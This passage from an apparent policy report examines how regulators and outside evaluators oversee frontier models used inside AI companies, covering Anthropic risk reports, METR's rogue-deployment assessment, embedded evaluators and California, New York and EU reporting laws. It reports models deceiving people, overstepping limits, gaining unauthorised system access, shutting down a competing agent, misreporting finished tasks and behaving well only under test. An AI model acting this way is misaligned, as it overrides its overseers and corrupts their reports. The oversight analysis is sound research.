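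Claims 5 and 6 are about safeguards, which Anthropic thinks would probably mitigate a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment. It thinks they are only "somewhat likely" to mitigate one from unknown, pervasive misalignment. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered the right threats, and Claim 8 is that there is little risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment.

Because Claim 6 is weak, a lot depends on Claim 3, that unknown and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports it with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. It judges that each line of evidence makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining them this way has the same weakness as multiplying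 the miss rates of the two checks in the coding example, because several lines of evidence could fail at once if models recognised tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic lists this possibility among the section's limitations, alongside hidden capabilities, sudden changes as models grow, and misalignment that is harder to find than expected. It also publishes Claude's review of the assessment.

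Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" in February to "low". SC Media attributes the increase to cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* also cites controlled experiments, including one in which Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent. The change since February shows that Anthropic's confidence fell while it was putting a more capable model to work. A reader who saw only the new rating would miss this and might be reassured.

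The public version is incomplete. ITmedia noted that Anthropic withheld some details about the cybersecurity results. Anthropic also removed an entire appendix from the February report, including its title, so readers could not tell what it was about. A reviewer who sees the full text can help by assessing the redactions, as METR (2026) did in its review of an earlier sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

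METR also reviewed the August report, but only the section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The review appeared on 20 October, 67 days after the report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review and should do so at least for the next report.

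thezvi noted that the August report covered events only up to 15 July. Model 2 had therefore apparently been in internal use for at least a month when the public learned of it. thezvi suggested that Anthropic might never release the model, because it was too specialised, too dangerous or too useful to competitors. In that case there might be no system card, and the risk report could remain the main public account of the model.

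### Two templates for reporting internal use

Laws in California, New York and the European Union touch on risks from internal use but leave developers a lot of discretion over what to report. Two papers from 2026 aim to provide more specific guidance. Delaney and colleagues wrote theirs for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and addressed it mainly to companies' safety teams. Charnock and colleagues list what a developer should disclose under four headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

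| | Delaney and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those riskier than anything the developer has released, including versions with fewer safeguards | Any model doing privileged work, such as AI research or making training data, even if the public can use it too |
| Capabilities | Benchmarks, the share of real engineering tasks the model can do, and its ability to detect tests or hide its reasoning | A few benchmarks, the model's relation to public models, and its share of the computing used to run models internally |
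| Use | Tasks, permissions, and how much of the model's code goes into products without human review | Tasks, how long the model works without human steering, and the share of changes to training that experts review |
| Safeguards | How often monitors catch bad behaviour and raise false alarms, attacks on the controls, and past breaches | Types of safeguard, attempts to fool them, and scores on misalignment tests |
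| People | Vetting, security violations and the number of staff with each type of access | Prohibited uses, rules for staff, who has access, and how the company updates its practices |
| When? | Within 14 days if the old safety case no longer holds, and otherwise every three months | Benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner |

The biggest difference is that Delaney and colleagues ask for an argument, while Charnock and colleagues ask for answers to specific questions. To make the argument, a developer has to explain why internal use is acceptably safe, present the strongest counterarguments, and justify leaving out any relevant type of evidence. Readers can compare the answers across companies without accepting the developer's reasoning. A director with an afternoon to prepare would probably get more from the argument, while a regulator with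 its own analysts could do more with the answers.

They also disagree about which models to cover. Once a developer releases a model, Delaney and colleagues generally drop it from the template unless staff have a version with greater capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. Charnock and colleagues keep it in as long as it does privileged work. The Charnock rule better suits a model that customers use for office tasks while the developer uses it to build its successor.

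Both papers would give regulators more information than the public gets. Delaney and colleagues put everything about insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or misuse a model, in a confidential annex, because describing the defences could help someone get around them. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and sharing sensitive details privately with regulators and trusted outsiders. They worry that news of a big shift towards internal use could push competitors to speed up. Both papers warn that a misaligned model could learn about its safeguards from what the developer discloses.

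Under the 14-day rule, a regulator would have had a new safety case for Mythos Preview by 10 March, counting from the model's first internal use on 24 February. That was four weeks before the public announcement, but staff could already have been using the model for two weeks. A regulator that wanted to prevent internal use from starting would need the case earlier.

### How far can an overseer rely on them?

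The developer writes the safety case for its own model. It chooses the claims, runs most of the tests and decides which threats to consider, so a weak case can still look thorough. OpenAI responds to this problem with the dissent report and by holding the senior leader of each run accountable for its safety case in performance reviews. The reviews give the leader a reason to ensure the case is sound, but also to make a weak one look convincing, and the dissenter still works for the same company.

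Outside review has already caught a weak argument in a risk report. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, automating research and development. METR read the report and some non-public material, then wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. The report's structure helped because a reviewer could accept the facts and still show that the conclusion did not follow from them.

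Most directors could not have written that review. They may not know whether a test for hidden capabilities is sound, and they will not learn how to judge one from 186 pages of technical argument. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of reports to regulators is similarly limited by the regulators' capacity to assess them. A good case can still show a non-expert what to question. A director reading Anthropic's August report could see that the company had limited confidence in its safeguards against one kind of misalignment, and ask what would happen if Claim 3 were wrong. They would still need an independent expert to tell them whether the answer was sound.

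A report can also go out of date before anyone has finished checking it. Anthropic's February argument covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but Anthropic staff had an early version of the more capable Mythos Preview by the end of that month. METR published its review on 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If a report's coverage ends a month before publication and the next report comes six months later, a reader could be relying on information that is seven months old.

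Developers can reduce the delay by updating a report when a model changes instead of on a fixed date. They can also write a safety case that covers later models within stated limits, as Anthropic did in its 2025 pilot. Neither method deals easily with gradual change. Internal models go through many short-lived versions, and Delaney and colleagues warn that small improvements and new tools can add up to a much riskier system even if no single change seems worth reporting. They recommend quarterly reports partly for this reason.

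An update also depends on the developer noticing that something has happened. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic did not know this when it published its February report. That summer, it scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three other incidents but missed this one, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company discovered it in August, after assembling more transcripts to share with METR.

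## What can outside evaluators see inside the companies?

While preparing transcripts for METR, a nonprofit, Anthropic found the incident it had missed. Outside evaluators can question a company's staff, test models that the public cannot use, and prompt the company to recheck its own records. But they see only what the company agrees to show them, and they have no authority to stop its work. For their findings to have any effect, they must persuade the company or tell someone else.

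### METR's first Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

Each of the four companies gave METR non-public details about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. Each also gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR then evaluated the models and wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose, METR published a public report on all four on 19 May.

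METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, as Delaney and colleagues recommend for safety cases. On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. METR drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of how they used agents.

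On motive, METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. On opportunity, the companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitors and found weaknesses, though METR thought current models would find these very hard to exploit.

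METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it highly robust. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This second conclusion assumes that the company investigates, so a director would still need to ask who was doing so. METR did not claim that any agent had started a rogue deployment, but it expected more robust ones to become substantially more plausible within months.

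Evaluators usually assess one model around the time of its release. METR instead assessed whole companies, and designed the process to be repeated at intervals. This approach is better for assessing the risk from internal use, because a company can use a model for privileged work for months before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

### What the companies could hold back

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on certain earlier evaluations for which METR had accepted such a right. As a courtesy, METR sent the companies a draft to comment on a week before publication. It made minor edits for accuracy or to add information, but the companies could not change the conclusions.

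The companies had more control over the evidence. Each could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR told readers about a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admitted that this judgement was subjective. It assured readers that nothing else important to its conclusions was missing, but some interesting supporting details were removed without readers being told.

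METR confirms in its summary that a company could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end but cannot tell whether a fifth joined and then withdrew.

METR disclosed what it had done to keep the companies' cooperation. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a regulator could learn from the report that monitoring varied in quality but could not easily tell which company to inspect first. METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

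METR's public report appeared 92 days after the assessment window opened and 64 days after it closed. Anthropic's staff had started using Claude Mythos Preview eight days into the window, and the model had been public knowledge for six weeks by the time the report came out. The companies could act earlier on their private reports, but a legislator who relied on the public one had to wait, even though METR was warning that the danger would grow within months.

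### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would give a team of embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

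The companies then had to agree on terms with the evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. This conflict is hard to avoid, since details of how a company trains its models can be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence of risk. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, a person familiar with them told Reuters.

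Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that outside evaluators' access had begun. Six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, company computers, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material, or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share it when a risk question requires it. METR keeps the team's work separate from its other projects with Anthropic.

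Anthropic cannot veto what this team publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. This is a stronger position than METR had in the spring, when it agreed not to mention most redactions.

Other evaluators have less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also developing a middle tier of access, in which evaluators would see less than METR's team but could publish without approval. Reuters reported that the company was in talks with more evaluators, including Hugging Face.

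Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic also wants evaluators who do not depend on it financially, a standard Accenture has difficulty meeting.

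METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although its *Featured Research* acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic and too small to be a check on it. METR had disclosed ties of a kind that might require an accountant to decline an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

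Gyges also objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor. The terms Anthropic published a month after Gyges wrote answer part of the criticism. They give METR the right to publish without a veto, so it could tell the public if it found something alarming. METR still could not order Anthropic to stop, and Anthropic is not legally obliged to let it stay.

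### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI had tried something similar before Altman's pledge. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but that OpenAI had them accompanied on site and kept their computers on the premises.

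OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. Outside readers had to rely on OpenAI's statement, though a director with the full report could ask for proof of the fixes.

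The four agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November are broader in some respects. thezvi quotes the main terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
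| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is not settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models; both sides intend a longer assessment in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

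Transluce's terms matter most for unreleased models, because the public will not hear about any problem Transluce finds in a model that OpenAI uses only internally. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged agreeing to something narrower. According to thezvi, the evaluators can talk only to certain people and have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was one of the main purposes of embedding evaluators.

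Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to speak. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

Three safety researchers lost their jobs at OpenAI shortly before the agreements. The company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if the researchers did break the rules, an employee might reasonably conclude that it was safer to err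 on the side of telling evaluators too little.

### A conclusion without most of its evidence

That autumn, METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), began before the embedded team arrived. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and METR interviewed employees. METR published the results on 5 November, with a much shorter delay after the last data than in the spring.

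METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speedup to AI, though with considerable uncertainty. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi pointed out that someone who knew only the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Results from internal models made that argument untenable. A government that judges the speed of progress by public releases could therefore notice a change too late.

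Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, which it could not do for OpenAI's monitoring system. It reported seeing no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but its analysis of the possible bottlenecks was redacted. In May, METR had shown readers why an argument in Anthropic's risk report did not support its conclusion, but the redactions prevented readers from examining METR's own argument in the same way.

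ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions. He conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drove the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious reason to keep the details from the public, but a weaker one to keep them from a regulator that can protect secrets.

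More disclosure would not have settled every question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warned that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. Data on how staff use a model help with this problem but do not solve it.

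On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the company's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this possibility 113 days after 15 July, which reduced the time to prepare that an early warning is meant to give.

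### The planned second assessment

In May, METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. As of 23 November, METR's *Updates* listed no second Frontier Risk Report and no announcement that work on one had begun. METR could be working on it privately, since the first took three months from the start of its assessment window to publication. Lack of money is unlikely to be the obstacle, because METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

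Since May, METR's risk assessments, including its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, have focused on Anthropic and OpenAI. METR has not published a newer assessment of the agents Google and Meta use internally.

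## What must developers tell regulators before release?

Four companies gave METR inside access voluntarily. A law can compel a developer to report, and the duty can begin before the public knows that a model exists. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act has covered the largest general-purpose models since August 2025. Under all three laws, a developer must give its fullest account of a model only at release. Before that, regulators get much less information, and in most cases they cannot use it to stop anything.

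### The federal duty of 2023

The US reporting requirement that applied earliest in a model's development is no longer in force. It came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. It applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (the calculations a computer performs during training), or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

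These companies had to report continually to the federal government on current and planned training runs, the physical and digital security around them, who held the model weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harm. Officials could therefore have learned of a training run before it began, but the order gave the government no power to refuse permission.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers to make these reports quarterly. It never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order that required them on 20 January 2025. The federal government now relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily, as under Executive Order 14409.

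### The current laws compared

The states have taken over part of the federal role. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Delaney and colleagues describe the RAISE Act's text as substantially identical to SB 53's. Illinois has enacted a related law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, groups it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

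In the EU, many of the details are in a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. The Code binds only its signatories, and other developers have to show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
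| Which developers? | Those that have started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heavier duties need annual revenue above $500 million | Similar developers, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What does the regulator get before release? | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | The developer's registration, and similar summaries | Notice of the model, and the company's safety framework |
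| When? | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Registration before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state; summaries as in California | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will |
| What is due at release? | A public transparency report | A public transparency report | A confidential model report |
| How soon must the developer report an incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
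| Who reads the filings? | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office |
| What stays confidential? | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | Internal-use summaries | The full model report |
| Can the reader stop the work? | No | No | The Commission can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn |

New York's registration comes earliest of the state duties, because a large developer must file before it develops a frontier model there. The registration covers the company rather than each model, so an official would know whom to contact but not what the company was training.

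### California's confidential summaries

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models, by default every three months. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lets a developer set "another reasonable schedule" by informing OES in writing, without needing its agreement.

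A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
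- evade the control of its developer or user.

That definition leaves out some of the risks of internal use that worry people, such as the unnoticed gathering of power that Stix and colleagues feared. A developer could omit that risk from its summary unless it could also lead to one of the listed harms.

SB 53 requires a developer to summarise any assessments it has made, but does not set out what an assessment must contain or how long a summary must be. The duty to assess comes from the developer's own safety framework, which it must publish and follow. The framework has to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight, but Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for that plan. A company with a vague framework may therefore have much less to summarise than one with a demanding framework.

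The schedule does not depend on when staff start using a model, either. Suppose a developer files on 1 February and gives its staff a much stronger model on 24 February, the day Anthropic made Mythos Preview available internally. The next quarterly summary is due on 1 May, 66 days later. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so on this schedule OES could have first learned of the model from the news.

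California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law. The Legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety. Confidentiality should also make it easier for a developer to be frank, since competitors will not see what it files.

But the secrecy may also keep the information from people who could act on it. SB 53 expressly lets OES and the attorney general pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the clause does not mention internal-use summaries. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a January 2026 paper by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, discusses the clause as though it covered them. OES may be able to share the summaries in practice, because nothing in SB 53 expressly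 forbids it, but it would have to reconcile that with its duty to limit access.

A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to others. The report summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, and a system card can serve as the report. A limited launch to trusted customers counts as deployment, but giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can test it does not, so a company can have several evaluators working on a model without publishing anything.

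### Incidents California does not hear about

A developer's other route to OES is the incident report. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

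Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that a developer must report even if no harm has followed. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft.

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was the first major test of the threshold. California said the attack did not meet it, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a tougher bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Pho that the veto was a mistake.

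A high threshold helps a small office, which could miss the serious incidents if developers reported every sandbox failure. But an attack by agents on another company's systems is an early warning of the loss of control that SB 53 is meant to address, and an overseer who is told only about deaths learns of the problem too late to prevent them. Newsom seems to have accepted this. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that in September he told state agencies to propose adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the duty. The resulting recommendations, which need legislation, would also cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours.

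### Who reads the California filings?

Developers file through a secure portal on the website of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The portal accepts incident reports from developers and the public, and periodic summaries from developers, according to Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page gives no count of either, so an outsider cannot tell from it which companies have filed or how often.

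OES must send the Legislature its first annual report by 1 January 2027, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* does not yet list one. The report will contain anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents OES has reviewed. SB 53 does not require it to cover internal-use summaries, so the Legislature could read the report every year without learning whether OES had received any.

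The law also requires OES to review developers' incident reports, but it does not require the office to review the summaries or respond to them. OES must only set up a way to submit the summaries and keep them secure. Staff may well read them closely, but a developer could submit an alarming summary, hear nothing back, and still be complying with the law.

Little is public about the staff at OES. Michael Chen moved there after working at the University of Oxford, where he contributed to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues on how to carry out SB 53. At least one person at OES therefore has experience in AI policy, though he may not be someone who reads the filings.

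The Carnegie report describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage and disclose their risks while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The law's text provides more clearly for the trust than for the verification. SB 53 does not give OES a right to demand the assessment behind a summary, interview staff or test a model. California also cannot order an immediate shutdown, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

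Only the attorney general can sue a large developer for SB 53's penalties. The violations include failing to file, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and breaking the company's own framework. The last of these gives voluntary promises some legal force. If a framework committed a developer to halting internal use after a certain test result, continuing that use could lead to a penalty. However, the developer can change its framework first, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with tens of billions in revenue.

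### Notification and model reports in the EU

A developer generally has to tell the EU about a particular model earlier than any US state. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. California's threshold is ten times as high.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to a recital (an explanatory passage before the Act's articles), developers allocate computing in advance and so can know before training ends. The Commission could therefore receive a notice while the model is still in pre-training.

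But the notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, though the provider can also argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Like log-perplexity, training computation indicates that a model will probably be powerful, but not what it will do.

The Code of Practice requires developers to give the details in a report for each model. The developer describes how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and lists its security measures. It must also explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, what conditions would make that reasoning fail, and how it decided to go ahead. The report is close to a safety case and contains much more information than SB 53 guarantees OES.

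The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the report by the time the developer places the model on the market. But a developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version, so customers could be using the model for three weeks before officials see all the evaluation results.

The developer must update the report when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because the model can use new tools or more computing power when it runs. The developer decides whether a change is material.

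Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, though the power to withdraw is of little use if the developer has never put the model on the market. No US state regulator has comparable powers under the laws in the table.

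### Does the EU Act reach purely internal use?

The Act is unclear about whether the Commission has any authority over a model that only the developer's staff use. It regulates AI systems, such as a finished coding agent, separately from the models inside them. A system can fall under the Act through "putting into service", which includes a company supplying it for its own use. For general-purpose models, though, the Act's provision on scope mentions only "placing on the market".

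Kwon and Casper draw on a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, a lead author on *AI Behind Closed Doors*, to connect internal use with placing a model on the market. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Internal use normally involves building such a system, because staff connect the model to tools, code and computing infrastructure. On this reading, most models that do real work inside a company are covered.

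The Act also exempts some research, but Kwon and Casper think the exemptions are narrow. One covers research, testing and development before a system enters service, so it ends when staff start relying on the system. Another covers systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up work on the next commercial model is product development and should not qualify.

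The opposing argument can also rely on Recital 97, which goes on to exclude a developer's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that an agent helping its researchers fits this description. The reply is that an agent that writes much of the code for the company's next product is essential to supplying it. That reply is strong when the model is deeply involved in building a commercial successor, but much weaker when a small team is only trying the model out.

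Location also complicates Kwon and Casper's argument, which concerns systems that a company deploys internally in the EU. If an American developer's staff use a model only in California, the link to the EU is much harder to establish.

Delaney and colleagues conclude that the Act does not explicitly specify whether it covers internal use, and Kwon and Casper acknowledge that the key boundaries are untested. Both papers still find support for covering internal use in the Code, which requires signatories to assess risk across a model's whole life and to guard against models sabotaging the company or copying themselves outside it.

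Kwon and Casper's conclusions are hard to reconcile. They argue that internal use can count as placing a model on the market. But they also say regulators will mainly see a high-level safety framework for internal-only models, because the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market. If their reading of Recital 97 is correct, internal use should trigger the detailed report as well. They may just be describing what companies are likely to do until a regulator or court settles the question. A developer that prefers the narrower reading has little reason to volunteer a report before then.

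### Three gaps tested against the texts

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that can let internal systems escape oversight: unclear scope, compliance checks that do not keep up with changing systems, and regulators' lack of independent information. They trace all three to product law, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act never define "extensive" internal use, but this matters less than critics suggest. In SB 53, the word appears only in the requirement that a safety framework describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally". The duty to send summaries applies to any amount of internal use. The bigger weakness is that the developer writes the framework that determines what it assesses.

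California also has no register of covered developers, as Kwon and Casper point out. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. New York's register should solve this part of the problem for companies active there.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A developer building a secret system for a federal agency might therefore have to tell OES very little about it.

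Kwon and Casper worry that small changes to a system can add up between reports, and they consider the state summaries, which they describe as quarterly, too slow. The problem is worse than they describe because both state laws let the developer choose another reasonable schedule, so the interval could be longer. The EU requires updates after material changes, which can bring reports sooner, but a company can still treat each small step as immaterial.

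The information gap is the most serious. The texts confirm most of it, since OES cannot check the summaries it receives. The ban on misleading statements gives developers a reason to be honest, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general would probably need documents or witnesses from inside the company to prove a breach. Kwon and Casper compare this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where sponsors submit detailed protocols to the regulator before the trials start.

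The EU's position is better, since the Commission can demand documents and test models. Kwon and Casper reply that officials cannot ask for details of a system they do not know exists. The Article 52 notice should help with models intended for the market, because it can alert the Commission months before release. If a developer plans to use a model only internally, whether it must send the notice at all depends on how far the Act covers internal use.

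## How are governments shown unreleased models?

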